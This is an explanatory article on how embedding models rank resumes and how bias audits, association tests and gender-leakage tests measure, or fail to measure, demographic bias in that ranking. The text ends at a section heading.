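# Bias audits of embedding-based resume ranking and what they miss

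## How resumes are ranked by text embeddings and what counts as bias

Embedding-based resume ranking sorts job applications by how closely their content matches a job description. A language model turns each resume and the job description into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector) chosen so that texts with similar content have nearby vectors. Software then ranks the applicants by how close each resume's vector is to the job description's. The method appeals to staffing firms and software vendors because keyword search misses people who describe the right experience in different words.

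Besides qualifications, a resume usually includes a name, and the colleges, hobbies and phrasing in it differ on average between men and women and between ethnic groups. All of this text can affect the resume's vector. Researchers have tried to measure how much it affects who ranks higher, and some governments now require employers to check. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a bias audit, a report that compares how often a tool favors people of each sex, race and ethnicity. Such a report may not detect the bias that researchers find, partly because of how the ranking works.

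### From upload to recruiter

In *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that handles job applications, such as a resume sent to a staffing agency by a truck driver in France. All but one of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, an international staffing company.

In the first step, parsing, a large language model rewrites the resume as a short English text with fixed fields for role, skills, expertise, education and domains. It does the same to the job description, so that "Conducteur PL" becomes "heavy goods vehicle driver". There is no field for a name, which probably keeps most names away from the embedding model. Jobvite's *Transparency and Ethical Behavior in HR* lists name, address, age, race and gender among the data the company removes before matching. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching* describes embedding every resume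 and job description but doesn't mention removing names first. Whether a name reaches the model therefore depends on how the vendor designs the product.

ManpowerGroup then embeds the text with EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google. The model splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), computes a vector for each token based on the token and its context, averages those vectors, and rescales the average to length 1. This turns the driver's work history into 768 numbers. If a name remains after parsing, it affects the average directly through its own tokens and indirectly through the vectors of neighboring words, which depend on context. The agency embeds its candidates in advance and stores the results, so it only has to embed the new job order before searching a very large pool.

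Software then scores every stored resume against the job. The score is usually the cosine similarity, which the example below works through, but it is seldom used alone. ManpowerGroup first drops candidates who live outside a set radius. It then merges the embedding ranking with a keyword ranking, using a formula in which each list contributes 1/(60 + rank) or something close to it. A driver who ranks tenth on both lists gets 1/70 + 1/70, or 0.0286. If something in the text lowers him to thirtieth on the embedding list only, he gets 0.0254, roughly the score of someone who ranks nineteenth on both. The keyword ranking therefore reduces the effect of the lower embedding rank but does not remove it. Where neighborhoods differ in ethnic makeup, the distance filter alone can also change who is in the pool, and no test of the embedding model would detect that.

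Then the system applies a shortlist cutoff, the rank or percentage above which it passes candidates on, so small differences in score can lead to different outcomes for people. In *Mira-Embeddings-V1*, Liang and Cao (2026) of the recruiting company OpenJobs AI name the main risk as missing a qualified candidate who "then receives no exposure at all". This can happen even without demographic bias. They tested 300 real job descriptions with about 200 candidates each and measured the share of suitable candidates ranked in the top 50. Their baseline caught 69% and their improved model 78%, which still left out more than a fifth of the suitable candidates.

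Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the shortlist produced by the embedding stage. As Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConFit v3*, embeddings can rank tens of thousands of resumes cheaply but give no reasons for the order. A large language model can compare candidates and explain its ranking, but it costs far more per resume, so the researchers give it only the top 20. A reranker might undo some of the first stage's bias or add its own, but it cannot bring back candidates whom the first stage left out.

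In the last step, a recruiter reviews the ranked applications. Vendors stress this step. Greenhouse's *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* states that its tool cannot advance or reject a candidate automatically, and Workday's *Demystifying AI in Hiring* makes a similar point. Both statements can be true while the ranking still largely determines which applications are read, since a recruiter with 500 applications and time for 50 will mostly open the ones at the top.

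### What the models learn, and what they don't

Many products start from an off-the-shelf embedding model, a general-purpose model used as released, without training on hiring data. Such a model learns which texts are similar through contrastive training, which *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), a survey, describes as the widely accepted objective for these models. The developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, and training moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of unpaired texts further apart. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) lists typical pairs: the title and body of a web page, the title and abstract of a scientific paper, and a forum question and its answer.

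In the version that both ManpowerGroup and OpenJobs AI use, the model works on a batch of *N* pairs at a time. For each first text *a*ᵢ it must pick out the true partner *p*ᵢ from among all the partners in the batch. The quantity that training reduces is, in its basic form,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\tau\, s(a_i,p_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\tau\, s(a_i,p_j)}}$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model separates near misses. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right partner. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to raise it.

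That formula has no term for names, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving different vectors to two resumes that differ only in the name. If anything, it favors models that use names, because a web page about a person tends to have that person's name in both the title and the body, and a model that discarded names would be worse at matching the two. This is inferred from the objective, not from an experiment, and it doesn't show how large the effect on a resume is. But it means a model would ignore names only by luck or through later intervention.

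Training an embedding model on hiring data does not necessarily make it less biased. Each of ManpowerGroup's training pairs, drawn from North American records, matches a job with a resume that progressed in the hiring process. Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes are noisy proxies for real fit, and they list client preferences among the causes of the noise. If clients used to prefer men for warehouse jobs, resumes with masculine cues would appear more often as correct matches. A model trained on those pairs could learn to favor these cues as well as relevant qualifications, such as a forklift license.

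Developers can train an embedding model to ignore a particular difference between texts. Liang and Cao built 3,317 pairs of job descriptions that differ only in wording, to train their model to ignore paraphrasing, and 9,951 pairs in which the title is the same but one role is narrower, to train it to distinguish jobs by scope. The same technique would work for resumes that differ only in the name, but they describe no pairs of this type.

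### A worked example of cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a resume **r** and a job **d**,

$$\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{r_1d_1 + r_2d_2 + \dots + r_nd_n}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

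In an invented example with vectors of three numbers instead of 768, the job has the vector (0.78, 0.62, 0.08). Two resumes are identical except for the name, and their vectors are (0.70, 0.70, 0.14) and (0.70, 0.70, −0.14). For the first resume, the products add up to 0.546 + 0.434 + 0.011 = 0.991, and dividing by the vectors' lengths, which are both almost exactly 1, gives a score of about 0.992. For the second, the last product is negative, and the score is about 0.969. If the shortlist has one place left and a rival applicant scores 0.98, the rival would get the place over the second applicant but not over the first.

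The scores depend as much on the job's vector as on the resumes' vectors. Changing the job vector's third number to zero gives both resumes a score of 0.984, whatever the name, and changing it to −0.08 reverses their order. A difference between names therefore affects a score only when the job's wording gives its vector a component in the direction in which the names differ. This is one reason to expect name effects to vary from job to job.

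Whether a score gap affects the shortlist also depends on the nearest competitor's score. If that competitor had scored 0.95, both versions of the resume would have made the shortlist despite the gap between them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from ManpowerGroup, tests for these effects separately. It tests whether an added identity signal shifts the score or rank, then whether it moves anyone across the shortlist cutoff, and finally whether the people it pushes out come disproportionately from one group.

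A gap of 0.02 can matter because resume scores bunch together. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, compared real resumes with real job descriptions under three embedding models. Resumes from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than resumes from the wrong one. The invented name effect of 0.02 is about half that difference.

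### Three routes from group membership to score

An applicant's name is the most direct way for group identity to affect the ranking, and the easiest to test, since an experimenter can change the name and hold everything else fixed. Wilson and Caliskan added a name to the start of each resume and found that it changed which groups made the top 10%. The name is also the easiest signal to remove, because a parser can delete it before the resume is embedded, as long as it does not also appear in an email address or the title of a publication.

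A harder case is the proxy, a feature that is not itself a protected trait but is correlated with one, such as a college, a hobby or a choice of verbs. Wilson and Caliskan cite Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that women's resumes more often contained words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words like "repaired" and "competed". Vendors handle such features differently. SmartRecruiters (2025) reports in a white paper on its matching product that it excludes the names of universities and employers from the ranking. Eightfold embeds companies, degrees and schools with its own models and uses the similarity between a candidate's past employers and the hiring company as a feature.

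Neither choice is clearly wrong, because many proxies are also qualifications. Fluency in Arabic may suggest a North African background, but the job may also require it. Experience at a well-known bank is relevant when an applicant applies to another bank, but considering it also carries over any bias in the first bank's hiring. Removing every word that serves as a proxy would make a resume useless.

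The third route is through features unrelated to meaning, such as document length. These can change a score, and if they differ between groups, they will move the groups apart. Length acts in at least two ways. Models accept a limited amount of text, so a long resume may lose its ending; Wilson and Caliskan cut theirs at 1,300 tokens. And in a short resume, the name makes up a larger share of what goes into the vector. When they reduced each resume to a name and a job title, more of their tests showed a significant gap between groups. This result shows that length changes how much the name counts, but not that women's resumes are shorter than men's or Black applicants' shorter than white applicants'. Without such a difference, length alone would not favor anyone. How often a name occurs in the model's training text is a similar feature. A difference between groups is easier to expect here,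 because names common in a minority population will tend to be rarer overall.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, which only partly match these routes. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact concerns procedures that look neutral but cause adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. Such a procedure can be unlawful regardless of intent, unless the employer can show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

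A score that drops when only the name changes resembles disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same record fare differently based on a signal of race or sex. A court might not call it that, since it can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. The effects of proxies and length fit more naturally under disparate impact. A ranker can show either kind of bias without the other. If it favors male names for engineering jobs and female names for nursing jobs, it may pass men and women at equal rates overall while treating individuals differently in every case. A ranker that never receives a name may still pass far fewer women because it scores unbroken work histories higher.

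Measuring adverse impact takes two calculations. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who advance to the next stage of hiring. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

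That figure is exactly the threshold that US enforcement agencies set in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. With 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, below the threshold. The rule is a heuristic for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. It is not the legal test of discrimination and could not be, because the ratio alone doesn't show whether chance could explain the gap. If an employer passes on 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is only 0.6, but chance easily produces a gap of that size, and two more women would have erased it. If a large employer passes on 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, above the threshold, but the gap is about thirteen times its standard error.

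The ratio also depends on the cutoff. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Advancing the top half selects 54% of the men and 46% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.85. Advancing the top 10% selects 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. The same scores therefore pass the rule at one cutoff and fail it at the other. This matters for New York's bias audits, which use the share of each group scoring above the median when a tool produces scores.

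According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines. Congress wrote disparate impact into statute in 1991, so it would remain part of federal law even if the guidelines were rescinded.

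### How common embedding ranking is

Nobody appears to have counted how many employers rank resumes with embeddings. Wilson and Caliskan repeat an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use some AI assistance in hiring, but that covers any kind of AI, from chatbots to interview scheduling. People who build these systems do describe embeddings as standard. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), written at the staffing company Randstad, calls them the backbone of modern job and candidate matching, and Eightfold mentions in passing that many systems use them. These insider impressions are useful evidence, but they are not market data.

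Documented systems differ in how much they rely on embeddings. Those at ManpowerGroup and OpenJobs AI come closest to simply ranking resumes by cosine similarity, though both companies train their models on recruiting text. Eightfold feeds its embeddings and hundreds of other features into another model trained on past hiring outcomes, so an applicant's final score is a prediction rather than a cosine. Avature, another hiring software vendor, describes embeddings of skills and job titles rather than whole resumes. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a contrastively trained model that retrieves 1,000 results from as many as 1.3 billion documents, but it is for people searching for jobs or for other people, which is a different task from ranking applicants. Evidence about bias in one of these designs only partly applies to the others.

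Vendors disclose little about how their ranking models work. Eightfold's (2025) public notice, posted in connection with New York's law, describes the inputs to its matching model and the resulting score from 0 to 5 but does not name the underlying language model. Workday says its tools do not consider protected characteristics but does not describe its method. SmartRecruiters names two of the language models behind its matching tool. ManpowerGroup discloses the most of these companies, including its embedding model and training formula, but its engineers withhold the size of the training data, the value of τ and the scheme that turns hiring outcomes into training weights. Wilson and Caliskan note that most commercial screening tools are closed to outside examination, and ran their own experiments on three openly available models instead.

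## Association tests on embeddings

Anyone can download an off-the-shelf embedding model and test what it associates with different groups. The oldest method is the association test, which checks whether a model places words or texts linked to a group closer to some concepts than to others. The test requires no resumes, applicants or hiring records. It does not rank applicants, and researchers disagree about whether its scores predict bias in the tools companies build on a model.

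### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the standard association test for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The researchers modeled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. The researchers ran it on GloVe word embeddings, which GloVe's developers had computed from 840 billion words of web text. Each word has one fixed vector of 300 numbers, whatever sentence it appears in.

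The test takes four sets of words. Two target sets, *X* and *Y*, represent groups of people, for example through first names. Two attribute sets, *A* and *B*, represent opposed concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant. For each target word *w*, an association score measures how much closer *w* lies to the first concept than to the second:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a})-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

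The effect size then subtracts the second group's average score from the first group's and divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of all the target words' scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

The division puts the effect size on a scale from −2 to 2. An invented example with two names per group and two words per concept shows the steps:

| Name | cos with "joy" | cos with "friend" | cos with "agony" | cos with "awful" | Association score |
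|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20 |
| Greg | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.26 − 0.14 = 0.12 |
| Lakisha | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Jamal | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04 |

The first two names average 0.16 and the last two 0.06. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.059, so the effect size is 0.10 / 0.059, or about 1.69.

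A permutation test then estimates how likely chance is to produce a gap at least this large. It divides the same names into two equal groups in every possible way, and *p* is the share of divisions that give a gap at least as large as the original. Four names allow six divisions, and only the original one reaches 0.10, so *p* is 1/6. This is the smallest *p* that four names can give, so no result from them could be significant. Sixteen names per group allow about 601 million divisions.

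The effect size can be large even when the gap between the two groups is tiny. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.69, because the gap and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. *d* measures the gap relative to the spread of the scores, whereas a ranking depends on the size of the gap itself. The effect size can also be positive when both groups are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, as all four invented names are here.

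Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to 32 of the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan had put on otherwise identical resumes in a 2004 experiment with US employers. The white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words than the Black-sounding names, with an effect size of 1.50 on one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 on a shorter list (both *p* ≤ 0.001). An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), spells out the test's big assumption, that closeness to pleasant words can stand in for an invitation to interview. The result shows that a widely used set of vectors had absorbed different associations for the two sets of names, but the test involved no decisions by an employer or screening tool.

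The score may also partly reflect how rare a name is. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) computed race-name scores from social media posts in US metropolitan areas. The scores tracked several measures of racial animus in those areas, but only through the frequency of the names. This is a serious confound for anyone measuring prejudice in a text. It matters less to an applicant, who loses a place on the shortlist whether the model responds to the race a name suggests or to the name's rarity.

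A second test in the 2017 paper bears more directly on job matching. It scores occupation words such as "nurse" and "engineer" by how much closer they lie to female words than to male ones. Across 50 US occupations, these scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women. The vectors of many job titles therefore have a component along the direction that separates female from male words, so a gendered name can raise a resume's cosine similarity to one job and lower its similarity to another.

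### From single words to sentences

Resume rankers embed whole texts, and a modern model gives a word a different vector in each sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted WEAT into the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT inserts WEAT's words into templates that carry as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", and applies the same formulas to the sentence vectors.

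The results varied widely across seven models. For racial names and pleasantness, the effect size was 1.07 on InferSent, an older sentence model, but only 0.05 on Google's BERT. Some results also contradicted each other. Testing male and female words against math and art should give similar results to testing them against science and art, but on BERT one test had a *p*-value of 0.00001 and the other 0.14. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence", and they suspected that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for such models.

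Part of the confusion came from a programming mistake. Husse and Spitz (2022) repeated the work in *Mind Your Bias* and found that the original code had retrieved vectors for characters instead of words from the ELMo model. The corrected vectors changed ELMo's race-name score from −0.38 to 0.37 and its score for gender and careers from −0.38 to 1.38. BERT's race-name score also rose, from 0.02 to 0.68, probably because Husse and Spitz had cleaned up the templates and used a slightly different version of the model. A company that relied on the earlier BERT score would have concluded that the model had almost no association between race and names in this test.

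In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced templates with Reddit sentences that contain the test words. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks one sentence per word at random, computes a WEAT effect size from the words' vectors in those sentences, and repeats this 10,000 times. The final score is a weighted average that gives noisier effect sizes less weight. With the names from the 2004 experiment and the longer word list, the score was 0.47 for BERT, 0.15 for ELMo, 0.01 for GPT and −0.23 for GPT-2. With the shorter list, BERT's score fell to 0.02. The same names can therefore have a moderate association, none or a reversed one, depending on the model and the choice of pleasant words.

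Neither kind of sentence looks much like a resume. The name is one of three words in "This is Katie.", so it strongly affects an average over the words, whereas in a resume it is only a word or two among several hundred. Reddit comments are more natural, but few list employers and certificates as resumes do. The attribute words are also far from real use, since a ranker compares resumes with job descriptions and not with words like "love" or "rotten".

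May and colleagues came closest to workplace text with the sentence "<name> is an engineer with superior technical skills", filled in with men's and women's names. They compared it with sentences calling the engineer likable or hostile. None of the effects for these sentences was significant after correcting for the number of tests, but one template yields few sentences, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

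### An audit of six multilingual models

Because of the problem with short texts, Yadav rejected both WEAT and SEAT for an audit presented at a workshop on hiring recommender systems in autumn 2026. Yadav used none of Randstad's data or production models. The audit covers six embedding models from two multilingual families, LaBSE and E5. Two are general-purpose models as released. The other four are base and large versions of E5 that were fine-tuned, or trained further for a narrower purpose. Binary fine-tuning trains a model to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents, while knowledge distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model.

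The first dataset, Bias-in-Bios, contains real biographies labeled by profession and gender. Yadav used the 99,000 in its test set, which cover 28 professions. Other researchers have used such biographies to predict gender, but Yadav measured the average cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's biography in the same profession. Yadav treats higher similarity as less bias because it means the model represents male and female surgeons, for example, more alike.

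| Model | Male–female similarity | Change from E5-Base | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.383 | – | – |
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – | – |
| E5-Base, binary fine-tuning | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.218 |
| E5-Large, binary fine-tuning | 0.719 | −0.057 | 0.00006 |
| E5-Base, distillation | 0.599 | −0.177 | 0.000000007 |
| E5-Large, distillation | 0.585 | −0.191 | 0.000000007 |

Distillation lowered the similarity by 0.177 to 0.191. The *p*-value is the smallest possible with 28 professions, which means that all 28 moved in the same direction. Binary fine-tuning of the base model made no significant difference. The large binary model did differ significantly, but Yadav had no untuned E5-Large to compare it with, so its change of −0.057, like the −0.191 of the large distilled model, combines the effects of fine-tuning and model size. The fair comparison is between the two versions of E5-Base.

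Even there, lower similarity between men and women need not mean more gender bias, because the measure includes no comparison with pairs of the same gender. Suppose that distillation lowered the average similarity of same-gender biographies from 0.780 to 0.602 (invented figures), while the male–female average fell from 0.776 to 0.599. The reported score would have dropped by 0.177 because the model had spread all the biographies further apart, yet the gap attributable to gender would have shrunk from 0.004 to 0.003.

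### Why raw cosines mislead

Embedding models differ in how close together they place texts in general. Many are anisotropic, meaning that their vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts get a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8, but without the third number, which they share, their cosine is 0.

This is why Yadav warns against comparing raw cosines across model families. LaBSE's score of 0.383 is about half that of E5-Base, but this may only show that E5 gives all texts higher similarities, not that LaBSE is by far the more biased of the two untuned models. The general level of similarity does not affect a ranking, so a change to the model that lowered every resume's score by 0.18 would leave the shortlist unchanged.

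Anisotropy can also change when a developer fine-tunes a model, so even versions of one model may not be comparable. Yadav checked for this by repeating the analysis after mean-centering, which subtracts the average vector from every vector, and after removing the top principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The difference between the distilled and original models was unstable and sometimes changed sign. The training method may explain why. MarginMSE, which Yadav gives as an example of a distillation objective, trains the student to match the differences between the teacher's scores, not the scores themselves, so it doesn't prevent all the cosines from falling together. Whatever the cause, the large shift on Bias-in-Bios is not good evidence that distillation increased gender bias, and Yadav does not treat it as conclusive by itself.

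The audit's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a second dataset, StereoSet. Each of the 2,106 items that Yadav used has a context sentence with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. An invented example is "The engineer was very ___", with the completions "nerdy", "sociable" and "triangular". The score is the average similarity of the context to the stereotypical completions minus its average similarity to the anti-stereotypical ones. The subtraction cancels any constant added to all of a model's cosines, but the score still changes if they are all multiplied by a constant factor. WEAT removes that effect too, because it divides by the standard deviation.

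On the profession items, the distilled E5-Base scored 0.0129 (*p* = 0.0004) and the distilled E5-Large 0.0066 (*p* = 0.016), while the original E5-Base scored 0.0018, not significantly different from zero. Yadav takes this as evidence that distillation increases bias, but the evidence is thin. Yadav ran 24 such tests without correcting for their number. Under the simplest correction, which multiplies each *p*-value by 24, only the distilled E5-Base result would remain significant. The profession items also mostly concern clichés about occupations, such as nerdy engineers, rather than the treatment of women or minorities within them.

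The results for the other categories are inconclusive. The distilled E5-Base had a significant gender score of 0.0132. Its binary counterpart scored slightly higher, at 0.0142, but that score was not significant. Binary fine-tuning may therefore look harmless partly because its effects are harder to measure. The original E5-Base had a significant preference for racial stereotypes (0.0094), and after distillation it had none (−0.0004), so distillation may have increased one kind of stereotyping and reduced another. The audit had only 79 items on religion, so it was very unlikely to detect any bias in that category.

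### Hundreds of millions of pairs

An earlier version of Yadav's analysis had a flaw that could affect many bias tests. To compare two models, it pooled all the male–female similarities within a profession, about 290 million pairs in the largest, and ran a significance test that treated each pair as an independent observation. The *p*-value was practically zero for a difference in average similarity of 0.0046.

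The pairs are not independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women there are a million pairs, and one oddly written biography affects 1,000 of them. More pairs from the same people add little information about how other people's biographies would score. Treating the million pairs as independent can make the margin of error up to about 30 times too small. The 290 million male–female pairs in the flawed test require at least 34,000 people, not the few thousand biographies Yadav describes, but that is still thousands of times fewer than the number of pairs.

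The corrected analysis treats the profession as the unit. It calculates one score per profession for each model, then tests whether the 28 differences lean in one direction. To estimate the margin of error within a profession, Yadav repeatedly resamples people rather than pairs. Because all the vectors have length 1, the average of all the pairwise cosines equals the dot product of the average male vector and the average female vector, so each new sample requires only two averages instead of millions of comparisons.

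CEAT appears to have a related problem. Its significance formula treats the 10,000 random draws as independent, although they reuse the same few dozen words. Guo and Caliskan report *p*-values below 10⁻³⁰ for effects as small as 0.07. GPT's score of 0.01 for the names from the 2004 experiment was significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000, and the researcher chooses the number of draws. The same error could enter an audit of a ranker that scores 50 resumes against 1,000 jobs and treats the scores as 50,000 independent observations. A very small *p*-value in such an audit may reflect the number of comparisons more than the size of the bias.

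### Whether association scores predict bias in an application

Even an association test free of these errors would be of little use to an employer if its score did not predict how the model behaves in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made English and Spanish word embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the balance of stereotypical sentences in the training text or by moving the finished vectors, for instance pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" or pulling it closer. Each time, they measured the WEAT score and then the bias of a system built on the embeddings, which they defined as the gap between groups in the system's precision or recall, two measures of its error rates. One system worked out which person a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution),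 and the others detected hate speech.

No correlation held across tasks, languages and methods. The clearest relationship was in coreference with word2vec embeddings, where systems with higher WEAT scores had moderately larger gender gaps. For English hate speech, the recall gap rose with WEAT scores when the researchers adjusted the vectors, but fell as scores rose when they changed the training text. In Spanish there was no consistent pattern. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure progress in removing bias.

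Later studies suggest that the correlation depends heavily on how closely the test matches the task. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech. An earlier study had found a strong correlation when it measured a model's internal bias and its application bias on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took the internal measurement from a different dataset, that measurement explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

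The most encouraging result for association tests comes from a task close to hiring. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), researchers fine-tuned five language models on Bias-in-Bios and compared their bias on that dataset with several association measures. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the models' bias, and other measures correlated less strongly. However, five models are very few for a correlation, and recognizing someone's profession differs from ranking applicants.

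*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares models' associations with their decisions, including hiring decisions, but it tests chat models rather than embedding rankers. It gave eight language models Chilean surnames that are either common or typical of the country's elite. Asked to divide 100 points among levels of social status, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the elite names 62 more high-status points than the common ones. The models also scored invented candidates, identical except for the surname, for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The surname had a negligible effect on these scores in five of the eight models, including Gemini, and a large effect in none. Across the models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20 (*p* = 0.633). With only eight models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from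 about −0.6 to 0.8, so this does not rule out a link. Gemini's results are more informative, because they show that a model can have a strong association that barely affects its decisions.

A chat model can be aware of what a surname suggests and still follow the instruction to judge the evidence, but it is doubtful whether an embedding ranker can. In the systems that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built, a further trained network stood between the embeddings and the output, and it could learn to use or ignore a gendered direction. A plain cosine ranker has no such network, and its score is a cosine, which is also what an association test measures. If the target words in the WEAT formula become resumes and the two attribute sets become engineering and nursing job descriptions, a resume's association score is its average match to the engineering jobs minus its average match to the nursing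 jobs. Such a test would need only rival applicants and a shortlist cutoff to become a ranking experiment. None of these studies tested a resume ranker, so this argument rests on the formulas alone. It applies to systems like ManpowerGroup's, and much less to Eightfold's, where the final score is not a cosine.

Association tests are practical because a vendor can run one in minutes, before it has any customers, and repeat it with the same texts whenever it changes the model. Companies have used them this way for years. Google's *text embedding models contain bias* (2018) applied WEAT to three newly released embedding models, including one for sentences, alongside the older GloVe and word2vec. Comparing versions of one model avoids some of the difficulties of comparing model families, but not all of them, as Yadav's centering results show.

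Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also tested this use, comparing altered versions of the same embeddings. Their negative result weakens the case for it, at least with generic word lists. If the test texts were resumes and job descriptions, a changed score would be a sensible reason to run a full ranking experiment, but an unchanged or neutral score would not justify skipping one. In the 2024 reanalysis, where the word lists matched the task and the correlation was strong, the coreference system still had a gender gap of about 0.1 in F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, when the WEAT score was zero.

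## Recovering gender from resumes with the names removed

Deleting names is the most common response to concern that a resume ranker favors men or women. Whether it works depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about gender, which a leakage test measures. The tester trains a classifier to predict applicants' gender from their resume embeddings, then tests it on applicants outside the training data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) say that a trait has leaked if a classifier can predict it more accurately than chance. Chance accuracy is 50% when men and women are equally numerous.

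An association test can only find the links its designer thought to look for, while the classifier in a leakage test can use any difference between the groups, including ones nobody would have put on a word list.

### Nine embedding models

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel tested nine embedding models for leakage. The models range from GloVe and fastText, whose fixed word vectors they averaged over each text, to two of OpenAI's commercial models.

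The data came from FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, half of them men's and half women's. In *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023) built it by adding made-up values for education, experience, languages and other qualifications to real biographies from Bias-in-Bios, the collection Yadav used for association scores. Each biography comes in its original version and in one with names, pronouns and titles removed.

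On the original biographies, the classifier identified gender with an accuracy of 0.969 to 0.995, depending on the embedding model. High accuracy is expected there because pronouns such as "she" reveal gender. On the scrubbed biographies, accuracy fell to between 0.745 (fastText) and 0.802 (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large). GloVe reached 0.757 even though an average of word vectors ignores word order, so most of the remaining signal seems to come from word choice.

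These figures deserve somewhat less weight as evidence about resumes because the classifier also received the profile's structured fields. Strictly speaking, the test measures leakage from the whole profile, not from an embedding alone. The fields probably added little, because Peña and colleagues designed the scores calculated from them to be distributed equally between men and women.

Occupation is a more serious problem. Peña and colleagues balanced gender within four broad sectors but don't describe balancing it within each occupation. Their healthcare sector contains nurses, physicians and surgeons. Suppose the three occupations were equally numerous and women made up 90%, 45% and 15% of them (invented figures). The sector would be balanced, yet a classifier given only the occupation would predict gender correctly 77% of the time. Some of what looks like gendered writing in the scrubbed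 biographies may only reflect occupation.

### Real biographies and real resumes

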